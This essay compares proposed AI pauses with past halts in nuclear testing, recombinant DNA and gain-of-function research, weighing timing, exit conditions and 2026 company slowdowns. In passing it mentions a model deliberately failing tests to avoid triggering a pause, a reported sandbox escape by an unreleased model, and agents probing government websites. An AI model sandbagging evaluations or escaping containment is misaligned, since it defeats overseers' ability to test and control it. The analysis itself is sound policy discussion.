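Compute would probably get cheaper the longer a pause lasted. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by Epoch AI's factor of 1.49 a year, the same money would buy about a quarter more computation after seven months, the length of the recombinant DNA moratorium, and about three times as much after a halt as long as the nuclear one.

A pause might slow that improvement, as Heninger expects. Manufacturers will develop faster chips only if they expect someone to buy them, and AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips. Racing cars, by contrast, made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so engine makers didn't notice when people stopped chasing the land speed record.

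Training methods could accumulate too, if the pause covered only the largest runs. Researchers could test many ideas on small models, much as weapons designers kept working without nuclear explosions. Engineers could also build better tools around existing models. But some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and nobody could find out which until the pause ended. A halt on all research into more capable AI would let fewer methods accumulate, but it would be far harder to enforce because small experiments are easy to hide.

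The people matter as much as the hardware. AI companies that kept earning money from their existing models could keep their teams together, as governments did with the weapons laboratories, and those teams would be ready to use the new chips and methods. If revenue or investment collapsed, the companies might be more like the virologists in 2017, who had ideas left over but not enough people or money to pursue them. Even well-funded teams would be out of practice, so some of the stored-up compute would go into relearning how to use it.

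## Do the three cases favour pausing AI early or late?

The three cases support preparing for an AI pause early, because people usually took years to agree on a halt. The cases are much less useful for deciding when the pause itself should begin, since each halt came early for some dangers and late for others.

Katja Grace, who wrote the 2015 case study of Asilomar, argued in 2026 for pausing as soon as possible, partly because stopping an industry takes time. She also expects that a successful first pause would make a second much more likely, because a major reason people don't support pausing is that they believe it can't be done. She thinks the public dislikes AI but feels powerless, and would push harder after seeing institutions change AI's course. She doubts that anyone will recognize the right moment to stop, since some models already seem somewhat dangerous and nobody can tell how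 dangerous the newest ones are.

Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, adds reasons to expect that waiting would make a pause harder. Human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people, would be worth so much money that the industry would lobby hard against stopping. If one person with a good model could do research that once took a team of PhDs, secret projects would be harder to detect. A company weighing a possible disaster against a certain loss of profit would be tempted to believe that continuing was safe. But Dickens concedes that by then AI might have taken enough jobs to create strong public support for a pause.

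According to the essay *Stop AI Now*, a worldwide halt would require the United States to decide to stop, agree with China on how to do it, and then bring in everyone else. A pause by the United States alone could start sooner but would last only until other countries caught up.

### How long it took to stop

| Case | First alarm | Halt began | Delay | Last step before the halt | Time from that step |
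|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing | Castle Bravo, March 1, 1954 (February 28 in Washington) | October 1958 | 56 months | Eisenhower's offer, August 1958 | 10 weeks |
| Recombinant DNA | Pollack's objection, June 1971 | July 1974 | 37 months | Berg's committee meets, April 1974 | 3 months |
| Gain-of-function funding | Airborne H5N1 disclosed, 2011 | October 2014 | About 3 years | Laboratory accidents, summer 2014 | About 3 months |

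Persuading people took up most of the delay. Eisenhower considered a moratorium within three months of Castle Bravo but took another four years to offer one that didn't depend on wider disarmament. Once leaders had decided, stopping took a few months at most.

The starting points are partly a matter of choice, and counting from the Gordon Conference vote of June 1973 shortens the recombinant DNA delay to 13 months. Influenza researchers also agreed to a voluntary halt in January 2012, soon after the H5N1 disclosures, which suggests that people who control the work can stop it much faster than a government can.

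Grace is therefore right that a halt can take years to arrange. But someone who prefers a late pause can accept this and start arranging the pause now. Waiting for clear danger before doing anything would be a mistake, because at the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports, the largest training runs would grow 125-fold during a three-year delay.

Some of Grace's readers replied that the United States government had recently shown it could move quickly when it put controls on Anthropic's Fable model. Others answered that restricting one model's release does not stop a company from developing the next.

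A late pause also makes a last-minute rush more dangerous. American crews used their ten weeks' notice in 1958 to set off 37 explosions in Nevada. AI companies with similar notice would have a reason to start their biggest training runs immediately. That rush might produce somewhat better versions of existing models if the pause came early, but it could produce a dangerous capability if the pause came just short of one.

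### Did one halt make the next one easier?

Virus research best supports Grace's claim that pausing becomes easier with practice. Influenza researchers voluntarily stopped some experiments in 2012, the government suspended funding for a wider range of experiments in 2014, and it suspended funding again in 2025 for a much wider range still.

However, new events set off each halt. The 2014 pause followed the laboratory accidents, and the 2025 one followed a pandemic and years of argument about Wuhan. A government that pays for research can always stop paying, so officials may not have needed the practice. They also did not clearly get better at it. NIH had to exempt almost half the projects it stopped in 2014, and the 2025 pause covered even more research that few people had thought dangerous.

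The nuclear moratorium had mixed effects on the treaty that followed. During the moratorium, the United States began proposing a ban that left out underground tests, and once Khrushchev accepted that approach in 1963, negotiators agreed on a text within weeks. But American officials had become more wary after the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. They insisted on staying ready to test in the atmosphere, and the treaty covered less than the moratorium had.

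One of Grace's readers offered pandemic restrictions as a counterexample. Opponents have had years to organize, and many people judge the restrictions more harshly now than in 2020, so they might be harder to impose again. Another reader replied that a pause in AI research would hardly disturb most people's daily lives. That seems right for a short pause, but many people could feel the effects of a long one that hurt investment.

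### Why others would wait

In 2023 Nora Belrose argued that a pause would set back alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Researchers make progress by trying a method, watching how a model behaves and correcting it. A pause would have restricted them to models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. As evidence, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 (2020), when safety researchers had no system resembling a general intelligence to study. They worked mostly on theory and, by her account, learned little of use. She also expected a pause to send research to less careful countries.

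Other writers that year favored a conditional pause, which would start when a model shows a named dangerous ability. In one example, the ability is copying itself and surviving without human help, and the pause begins when a model can complete 80 percent of the necessary steps with 80 percent reliability. Development resumes once the company shows that the risk won't materialize. Supporters think this would attract less opposition than an immediate halt, because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing. They also expect a pause to last longer if it begins after people have seen evidence of danger. They admit that a flat ban is simpler to explain and harder to game.

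*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers how the timing of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, affects people now alive. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but meanwhile people die of diseases that superintelligence might cure. The simplest version assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

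That comparison treats the choice as now or never. To find the best waiting time, Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at *p* and that safety work reduces it at a steady rate *r*. People die at a yearly rate of *m* = 1/40 before the launch and *n* = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The best wait in years is then:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)]

If the result is negative, the best choice is not to wait. The formula gives these waits for two starting risks:

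| Fall in risk each year | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Very slow safety work makes waiting pointless, and very fast work soon finishes the job. The longest waits fall in between.

A more elaborate version of the model does not use a steady rate. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Researchers can then study the real system and use its help. In this version, safety progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that. The best plan in the model is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

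In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström condemns this position as accelerationism. Bostrom leaves future generations out of the calculation, and anyone who gives them much weight would accept longer delays. The case for pausing late also depends on the windfall, which is an assumption of the model. If safety work went no faster after AGI than before it, a month's pause would add no more safety late than early.

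### What people learned by waiting

The early halt on recombinant DNA supports Belrose in one respect, because seven months of waiting produced almost no evidence about the hazards. The scientists at Asilomar still could not estimate them, and experts did not agree that K-12 was harmless until June 1977, after restricted work had resumed. But part of the delay came from not asking infectious disease specialists, who already knew a good deal about K-12. Some safeguards can also be built before the dangerous thing exists. Curtiss, for example, did not need to clone a tumor virus to develop weakened bacteria.

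During the halt, nuclear researchers had the problem Belrose describes of having to study a substitute. They used conventional explosives to study muffled explosions, and experts disagreed about whether the results applied to nuclear ones. AI safety researchers similarly have to guess whether a method that works on a weak model will work on a stronger one.

Access to real weapons did not prevent dangerous surprises, however. Americans had been exploding nuclear devices for nearly nine years when Castle Bravo, a test meant to show how a device worked, released far more energy than its designers expected and did harm by spreading fallout over a huge area. A late AI pause would carry the same risk if a training run produced a far more capable model than its developers expected.

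In virus research, nearly three years passed between the H5N1 disclosures and the pause without a burst of safety progress. The main development in that time was the accidents of 2014, which raised doubts about laboratories but revealed nothing new about enhanced viruses. A long official review during the pause then found that most projects would still be hard to judge. This is only weak evidence against a burst of safety progress in AI, because the biologists had no powerful AI to speed up their safety research.

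NIH tried something close to a conditional pause in 2016, when it let the Wuhan coronavirus work continue within a set limit on viral growth. The researchers apparently did not stop and report at once when a virus exceeded the limit. The arrangement was weak because NIH relied on the researchers to report on themselves. Independent testing of AI models might avoid that problem, but the testers would need enough access to the models and the authority to stop a company.

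Tests can also miss dangers that nobody has thought of. *Stop AI Now* compares this to playing a much better chess player, when you know you will lose but can't predict the moves. A capable model might also fail a test deliberately to avoid setting off a pause. Supporters of conditional pauses answer that a model would probably reach a low threshold well before it could deceive the testers, so the threshold should have a wide margin. That reply is persuasive if abilities grow gradually, but less so if they jump. A wider margin also makes a conditional pause more like an early one.

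### Would a false alarm discredit the next warning?

Bostrom worries that people would dismiss an early pause as pointless and then refuse a later one that they needed. Recombinant DNA is the best test of this worry, because the feared epidemics never came. Many biologists resented the rules, and NIH loosened them from 1979. Yet the false alarm had not destroyed biologists' willingness to stop. In 2012, 37 years after Asilomar, government advisers still cited the meeting as a model for handling dangerous flu research.

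The biologists gave up little, though, because their halt was short and narrow. An AI pause that cost investors a lot of money and then looked unnecessary would give opponents a much better argument. Some supporters of a pause now concede that one in 2023 might have seemed pointless in hindsight, but they expect people to see the need more clearly in 2026.

The 2025 suspension of gain-of-function research suggests that a pause may cause more resentment by being too broad than by coming too soon. Microbiologists objected largely because it stopped experiments that laboratories had done safely for decades. Berg's committee had kept its list of recombinant DNA experiments to pause short, partly to win over other scientists. An early AI pause limited to the largest training runs might therefore provoke less backlash than a late one that stopped most AI research.

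Bostrom also raises the possibility that calls for a pause are ignored and no disaster follows, which would discredit the people who gave the warning. People who campaign early run that risk even if they never achieve a pause.

### Temporary halts and lasting bans

In 2023, Matthew Barnett divided moratoria into those that end soon and those that become indefinite bans. He put the 1974 and 2014 biology halts in the first group, and moratoria on human cloning and heritable gene editing in the second. He also put the 1958 nuclear halt in the second group, describing it as a moratorium on above-ground testing that the 1963 treaty made law.

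The nuclear case does not fit, because the moratorium was neither soon lifted by agreement nor made permanent. The 1958 halt covered underground tests too, and it collapsed in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union then set off 244 devices by the end of 1962, some 175 of them above ground. They signed a treaty only after those tests, and it allowed underground testing to continue for decades.

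The biology cases also no longer fit their category. The 2014 gain-of-function pause lasted 38 months, and since July 2026 the government has prohibited funding for the most dangerous experiments. The recombinant DNA moratorium formally ended quickly, but the 1976 guidelines forbade several kinds of experiment and restricted many others. All three fields ended up with lasting limits on some of the work, while the rest continued.

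Barnett's larger worry was that an AI pause would never end. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date and delay its spread by more than ten years. He argued that a temporary pause would tend to be extended because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. His example was Germany, which suspended some nuclear power in 2011 for a planned three months and later abandoned it.

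In the three cases, the lasting bans fell on work that few people were determined to do. American officials saw little use for bombs too big to test underground, and nobody was selling enhanced flu viruses. Advanced AI has many eager customers, which makes a permanent ban less likely, although German nuclear power was shut down despite having customers. Commercial pressure would be stronger later, so a late pause would be harder to start than an early one, as Dickens argues, but also less likely to become permanent.

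### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies lead the field. Hatz replies that such differences can be informative, since it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

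Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that a president alone can order a nuclear launch, while AI can do harm through many ordinary users once a company releases it. Existing bombs stayed under government control when nuclear testing halted, but a halt in AI training would leave released models in the hands of anyone with access, including people who want to attack computer systems or build biological weapons. A pause that begins after release comes too late to prevent dangers of this kind.

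Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks the right precedent depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI requires vast resources and hardware that governments can monitor, nuclear agreements are a reasonable guide. If it becomes cheap and widely available, genetic engineering is the closer precedent. Today's largest training runs fit the first description, which is an argument for acting while governments can still find the hardware.

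Asilomar is also an awkward model for AI because the biologists who called for the halt ran the laboratories and could stop their own experiments. AI researchers who want a pause mostly work for companies whose managers and investors make that decision. According to Yi's history, Stanford applied for a patent on the technique during the moratorium, which makes it harder to believe that the scientists set self-interest aside.

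**Commercial stakes.** In July 1974 no company was selling products made with recombinant DNA, and Boyer founded Genentech 21 months later. AI companies already have large businesses to protect. *Stop AI Now* argues that stopping gets harder every day, as companies grow richer and AI becomes more embedded in society. This is a good reason not to wait, but it also means the easiest time to pause, the one comparable to 1974, has passed.

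**Rivals.** Only three countries had to observe the nuclear halt. An AI company can pause alone only while its lead lasts, and Bostrom estimates that the leading companies are months apart. Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, points out that Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite some of the strictest secrecy of the war. He concludes that an AI project could not count on a long lead at the end and should not leave its safety work until then. Bostrom suggests that closely matched American and Chinese projects might instead suspend large training runs together for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centers were idle.

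The resources needed to build a given AI system fall each year, which favors starting a pause later. Using Epoch AI's figures, supporters of conditional pauses estimated in 2023 that these resources fell by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At that rate, a developer would need only about one thirty-sixth as much after three years. An early pause would have to hold through those years while more groups became able to break it. Governments could slow the decline by also restricting research into chips and training methods, but that would require a much more intrusive agreement.

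**Safety research on advanced models.** Belrose's objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023, because models are now far stronger than GPT-4 and a pause today would leave researchers with much more to study than the one she opposed. Waiting longer would still give them systems closer to the dangerous ones, but they might not have long to study those systems. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* warns that there will be very little time for safety work once AI is smarter than people.

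AI could speed up AI research, and none of the three historical cases had an equivalent. Bostrom hopes that advanced AI will speed up safety research, while Dickens expects it to speed up capability research more, because progress there is easier to measure. If Dickens is right, the time between a convincing warning and a dangerous system could shrink to months. Governments took about three years or more to stop nuclear testing and to pause funding for gain-of-function virus research, which would be far too slow in that case.

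## What do the cases imply for how an AI pause should end?

None of the three halts ended because someone had shown the work had become safer. Khrushchev ended the nuclear moratorium for political reasons. The biologists at Asilomar ended theirs while they still couldn't estimate the hazards, and the US government lifted the gain-of-function pause once it had written a policy. These endings suggest settling four things before an AI pause begins: what condition will end it, who will build safeguards while it lasts, whether work will restart in stages, and whether anyone will monitor preparations for a restart.

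### What went well and badly in the three endings

The nuclear halt had no exit condition, so neither side knew what the other would treat as a reason to resume. The Soviet Union gave only two days' notice before it resumed testing.

Both biology halts had exit conditions, but the people in charge could meet them without reducing the danger. Such conditions at least allow a pause to end. If a pause required proof of safety, officials might wait forever or quietly drop the requirement. Even a pause with an easy condition can continue too long if nobody enforces a deadline, as the 2025 funding suspension did. The 1974 letter, by contrast, called for a meeting early the next year, which forced a decision.

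Biologists were slow to build safeguards. Weakened bacteria became central to the rules only at Asilomar, and NIH did not certify a strain until nearly two years later. If someone had started developing one in July 1974, the riskier experiments might have begun sooner. During the nuclear halt, the American government did pay for research on detecting explosions, which a test ban would need. In the gain-of-function case, most official effort went into assessing risks and designing a review procedure, neither of which makes an accident less likely in a laboratory that is already operating.

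Recombinant DNA research, unlike nuclear testing, restarted in stages, with containment matched to each experiment. The main fault in this approach was that NIH at first had no regular procedure for changing the rules.

The Soviet Union could resume full-scale testing at once partly because it had built a new test area during the halt without announcing it. A ban on such preparation would have been hard to negotiate, because each government wanted to be ready in case the other broke its promise. Even without a ban, inspectors watching the test sites would have given the United States some warning. The equivalent for AI would be tracking chips, data centers and plans for the next large training run.

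### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatories. It asks only for the ability to slow down, so it has no start date or exit condition. The signatories argue that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that the tools to slow down together do not yet exist. Governments could avoid repeating the biologists' delay by building these tools now.

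Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, having democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace, and seeking an agreement with China.

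In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states might build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is a condition for starting a pause, but it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so outsiders could not tell whether it had been met.

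The November essay also proposes that a company that has trained a much stronger model should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Amodei fears that AI models may soon be able to carry out recursive self-improvement, the process of using models to build better ones, without people. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially, but otherwise it would end on schedule whatever the tests had found.

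Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company may lengthen it over time.

A wait like this needs precise rules. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the wait start when a developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. It would initially last ten days and could rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to find. An auditor could release a particular model early in an emergency, for example to counter another model that was already causing damage.

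The rules would apply to any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. Comparing against that model would prevent a company from avoiding the rules by advancing in small steps, none of them large enough to count. The proposal restricts only the use of a new model inside the company, so the developer could keep training. Blocking training as well would let better methods accumulate unused, which is the overhang objection again, and would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

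Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

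Anthropic's delay did more to put people to work on safeguards than any of the three historical halts. According to The Straits Times, the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. But it set the standard itself and will decide whether that standard has been met, much as NIH decided whether its own pause covered a project it was funding.

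A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was just a normal gap between training runs, with the chips doing other training in the meantime. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham delay. An outside evaluator who could see the original schedule could settle the question. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices.

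OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, had already stopped training twice, both times after something went wrong. It first halted development in July, after the disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated system meant to contain it, and that OpenAI was moving resources to safety.

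In September OpenAI stopped training its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company said it would resume only when confident that it had "additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. Unlike the exit conditions of 1974 and 2014, this one concerns safety, but OpenAI was again the only judge of whether it had been met.

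On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed industry-wide limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. This approach resembles the staged rules for recombinant DNA.

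Those rules specified the containment for each experiment, but OpenAI's proposal does not yet set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty for breaking the rules, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI does suggest basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do, and measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A shared score would make the limits easier to compare across companies, but it would not show whether a safeguard works.

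### How a six-week delay became two or three days

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose risk figures Gan used, estimated how long Anthropic's steps would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the six-week delay would push them back by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate puts the figure slightly too low.

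The estimate is so small because Anthropic postponed a training run without stopping its research. Models of this kind, which simulate how AI speeds up its own development, generally treat capability as depending on training compute and how efficiently the company uses it. People, AI models and experiments all improve that efficiency, and continue to do so while a training run is delayed. The main loss is that researchers work with the old model for six more weeks.

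A much simpler calculation than the group's own shows how small that loss can be. Suppose the new model makes research *r* times as fast as the old one does. During a delay of *D* days, the company completes only *D*/*r* days' worth of research at the new speed, so it loses:

*D* × (1 − 1/*r*) days

With *D* = 42, a loss of two to three days corresponds to a new model that speeds up research by about 5 to 8 percent. If the model sped up research by 50 percent, the company would lose 14 days. If research stopped completely, the company would lose at least 42 days.

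AI already speeds up Anthropic's work by much more than 8 percent. The Straits Times reports that METR found the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. By the same formula, losing AI for six weeks would delay the work by about 21 days. But researchers would still have all the earlier models if one were postponed, so they would lose only the latest improvement.

The January run could also be larger than the one planned for November. Epoch AI reports that training compute grows fivefold a year, a rate that adds about 20 percent in six weeks. Anthropic could limit the increase by keeping the run at its original size.

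Waiting periods do better in these forecasts because they apply to each new AI model in turn. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to estimate their effect on superintelligence (ASI). The table combines its results with Lifland's, all of which are uncertain.

| Step | AI can fully automate AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
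|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | – |

Lifland's figures for the 60- to 90-day wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. The delay grows with each generation of models, but more slowly than the waits, because researchers keep working with the best model already in use.

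The mathematician Olle Häggström made a rougher estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes six more generations of models before AI escapes control, and no progress during each 14-day wait. That gives a total delay of 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37, but he still considers it hopelessly inadequate.

In September, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not gain that much time. If the delay kept growing at the rate between their 14-day and 60-day results, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months per model.

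These figures measure only lost time, so they leave out part of the steps' value. Fixing 18,000 security issues may reduce the danger even if it causes no delay. A company that has practiced a 14-day wait may also find a longer one easier to adopt, which Lifland considers a benefit.

### Halting until AI is safe

Some researchers want a halt that lasts until there is good reason to think going further is safe. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft international agreement for such a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban research that moves toward superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI. The restrictions would stay in place until AI development could proceed without the risks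 that prompted them, including human extinction.

This exit condition is tied to the danger itself, and neither biology halt had one that was. The draft also restricts preparation more than the 2026 company measures do. Under those measures, Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while a training run waits. A ban on the research itself would leave less accumulated progress to release if the agreement ended.

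Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then negotiate a deal such as MIRI's or the AI Futures Project's own plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's plan, published in July, would delay superintelligence until 2040. Lifland doubts that a slowdown in the United States alone could be enough, because making superintelligence safe will probably take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter.

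The most common objection, which Barnett makes, is that such a halt would never end. MIRI's condition is open to this objection because governments could disagree indefinitely about whether the risks had gone. Lifland thinks governments should have the power to block dangerous models, but he expects such judgments to be contested given the current state of risk assessment.

Supporters can reply that a long halt is the right result if nobody knows how to proceed safely. Lifland wants to prevent anyone from building AI that could threaten human survival until people know "with high confidence" how to do it safely. This reply answers the objection only for those who think the danger outweighs the harm of waiting. Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, and in Bostrom's calculation, people whom superintelligence might have saved die during the wait.

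The recombinant DNA case shows that evidence can lead to looser restrictions, but those rules let scientists keep working and learn from the work. A broad AI halt might block some of the safety research needed to end it. Opponents of AI might also sue to stop such research, as opponents of recombinant DNA research did. An agreement should therefore specify which experiments researchers may still do and who will fund them.

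A target date such as 2040 would be another safeguard against an endless halt. It would give governments a deadline for deciding, though reaching it would not show that AI had become safe. Governments could also schedule regular reviews, which would help most if the agreement specified in advance what evidence would justify raising the limits.

The opposite objection is that a halt could collapse without warning, as the nuclear moratorium did. Each side would by then have more chips than when it stopped, so the follower would need less time to reach the point where the leader stopped, as in Gan's two-country example. MIRI would address this by limiting research and monitoring chips, so that less accumulates and cheating is easier to detect. These measures would help only while inspectors had access, and a government planning to leave might shut them out first.

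Governments could also require notice before a country leaves an AI pause. Article IV of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty requires three months' notice before a country withdraws. A similar rule for AI would give the other side time to respond, but both sides might use that time to prepare to train, much as the nuclear testers used their notice in 1958.

Reviews can also give a single government control over whether the halt ends. It could end the halt by refusing to renew limits that expire by default, or prolong it forever by refusing to lift limits that continue by default. It would be better for the ceiling on training runs to rise in small, scheduled steps when governments failed to agree, with time to test the models at each step. This would avoid a sudden jump, but it would also let capabilities grow when nobody had shown that they were safe. A government could still break the schedule,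 so inspections would have to continue after the halt ended.

If talks fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland's plan is for the United States to resume development as slowly as it can without falling behind, while trying to slow China down. This resembles a staged restart, but its pace would depend on what American officials believed about Chinese progress, and fear of a hidden project could speed it up.

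No government has agreed to an international halt. In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. According to Condon, Trump told reporters the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".
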